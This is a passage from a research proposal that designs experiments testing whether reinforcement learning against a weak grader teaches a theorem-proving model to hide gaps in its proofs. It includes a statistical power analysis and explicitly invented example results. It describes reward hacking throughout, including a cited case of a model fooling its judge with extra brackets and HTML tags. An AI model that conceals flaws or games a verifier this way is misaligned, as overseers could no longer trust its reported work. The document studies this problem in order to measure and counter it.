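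Qu and colleagues released the supervised QED-Nano checkpoint, the problems for reinforcement learning and the training code, so other researchers could build matched arms from them. Every arm would start with whatever habits the checkpoint learned from its teacher. Researchers should first address the checkpoint's tendency to run out of space, perhaps by fine-tuning it further on shorter proofs.

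| Arm | Training from the supervised checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Weak grader | Reinforcement learning with a grader that misses many hidden gaps |
| Strong grader | The same reinforcement learning with a grader that catches most of them |
| Continued imitation | The same number of updates on further example proofs, without rewards |

The main comparison is between the two graders. The imitation arm shows how much further training on proofs alone changes the rate, although this training differs from reinforcement learning in more ways than lacking a reward. The imitation examples should come from the same source as the original supervised proofs.

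The weak grader should understand proofs reasonably well but miss hidden gaps. Training against a much weaker grader could produce nonsense rather than proofs with hidden gaps. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics against a small judge learned to fool it with extra brackets and HTML tags.

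Researchers can keep the graders otherwise similar by using the same model with different instructions. In Qu's tests, GPT-OSS-20B's average error was 1.21 marks under strict instructions and 1.56 under simple ones. Before training, researchers should also measure each grader's selection error on admitted and concealed gaps.

Both graders should give an admitted gap the same mark. If only one gave credit for admitting gaps, the experiment would also measure the effect of that credit. A fourth arm could use the strong grader but reverse some of its judgments at random, so that it wrongly accepts and rejects proofs at the same rates as the weak grader. If models concealed more gaps under the weak grader than in this arm, that would suggest that the pattern of the weak grader's errors matters as well as their number.

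#### Problems, checkpoints and experts

The problems should include true statements the model can prove, very hard true statements, and false statements. Some should be problems the starting model never solved, a kind that Qu and colleagues removed. The researchers should report how many GRPO groups in each arm have unequal rewards, because a strong grader may give every attempt at a very hard problem the same mark, leaving its arm with less to learn from.

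False statements make strong grading easier, because the strong grader can give zero marks to every claimed proof of one. Similar true statements should appear alongside them, or the model could earn more reward by refusing to prove anything.

Each arm needs several random seeds and a checkpoint saved about every 25 steps. Experts should grade proofs from the shared starting checkpoint, the final checkpoint and at least one in between, without knowing which arm wrote them. The final assessment should not rely on the strong grader, because one arm was trained to satisfy it.

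### How many proofs and training runs?

Suppose the strong grader's arm conceals 20 per cent of its flaws and the weak grader's arm conceals 35 per cent. The researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference with a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. If all the wrong proofs were independent, the number they would need from each arm is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.20(0.80)+0.35(0.65)]}{(0.35-0.20)^2} \approx 135$$

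The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance of detection. If 40 per cent of proofs are wrong, experts must grade about 340 proofs from each arm to find 135 wrong ones.

Proofs of the same problem are correlated because the problem's difficulty affects them all. With m wrong proofs per problem and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of wrong proofs grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For five wrong proofs per problem and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the required number rises from 135 to 243. Using the same problems in both arms offsets some of this increase, because part of the effect of difficulty cancels out.

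Proofs from the same training run also share that run's peculiarities. The next table assumes that the true concealed-flaw rate has a standard deviation of 5 points across otherwise identical runs. It leaves out the extra correlation between proofs of the same problem.

| Training runs per arm | Total wrong proofs needed per arm |
|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough |
| 2 | about 1,060 |
| 3 | about 320 |
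| 5 | about 210 |
| 10 | about 160 |

With one run per arm, the variation between runs alone gives the difference a standard error of about 7 points, but the test needs a standard error of about 5.4 or less. The figures for two or three runs are optimistic because they treat this variation as known, and it can't be estimated well from so few runs. The standard deviation of 5 points between runs is also a guess. If it were 10 points, five runs per arm would not be enough however many proofs the experts graded, and ten runs would need about 450 wrong proofs per arm.

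Five runs per arm is a reasonable minimum for a first experiment. If 40 per cent of the proofs are wrong and each proof takes 45 minutes to grade, obtaining 210 wrong proofs from each of the three arms would take roughly 1,200 expert hours. Helff and colleagues used 64 GPUs for about two days per training run, and at that rate the ten reinforcement learning runs would take about 20 days. A smaller pilot could test the graders and estimate the variation between runs, but a pilot that found no difference would provide little evidence about whether the weak grader had an effect.

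### Which result would support each explanation?

Suppose the common starting checkpoint conceals 20 per cent of the flaws in its proofs. These invented results show how the three arms would help separate the explanations.

| Weak grader | Strong grader | Continued imitation | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 20% | 20% | Training pressure from the weak grader |
| 35% | 35% | 35% | Imitation or another effect of further training on proofs |
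| 35% | 35% | 20% | Reinforcement learning in general, or a weakness that both graders share |
| 20% | 8% | 20% | An existing habit that only the strong grader reduces |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | An existing habit or honest error, with little effect from the verifier |

As with released checkpoints, the case that training pressure caused the increase would be stronger if the increase occurred mainly on very hard statements and false ones, and in gaps that the weak grader tends to miss.

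If all three rates stay at 20 per cent, the experiment can't separate honest error from a habit the model learned earlier. Adding another imitation arm with candid example proofs would help. If the model concealed fewer flaws in that arm, the wording of the examples would explain part of the habit. Honest error would be a more plausible explanation if the model kept making the same false claims and gave specific but mistaken reasons for them.

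### What would a strong grader still miss?

Comparing the arms can understate the effect of the weak grader's errors, because the strong grader also misses flaws. Suppose the concealed-flaw rate is 35 per cent under the weak grader and 28 per cent under the strong one, but would be 20 per cent under a grader that missed nothing. The arms would differ by 7 percentage points, although the weak grader's errors had caused 15.

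A strong grader may accept a false lemma because it has learned the same mistake as the prover, or fill in a missing step without reporting the gap. More attempts don't necessarily expose these errors. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes systems that revise a proof in response to a grader's comments and end with a deeply flawed argument that the grader almost fully accepts. Reinforcement learning could train a model to exploit the same weaknesses by rewarding flawed proofs that pass.

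Graders from other model families could find some of these flaws, and formal proofs could settle individual disputed lemmas. Human experts will also miss some, particularly if the strong grader has removed the obvious gaps and left only subtle ones. The false statements help guard against such misses.
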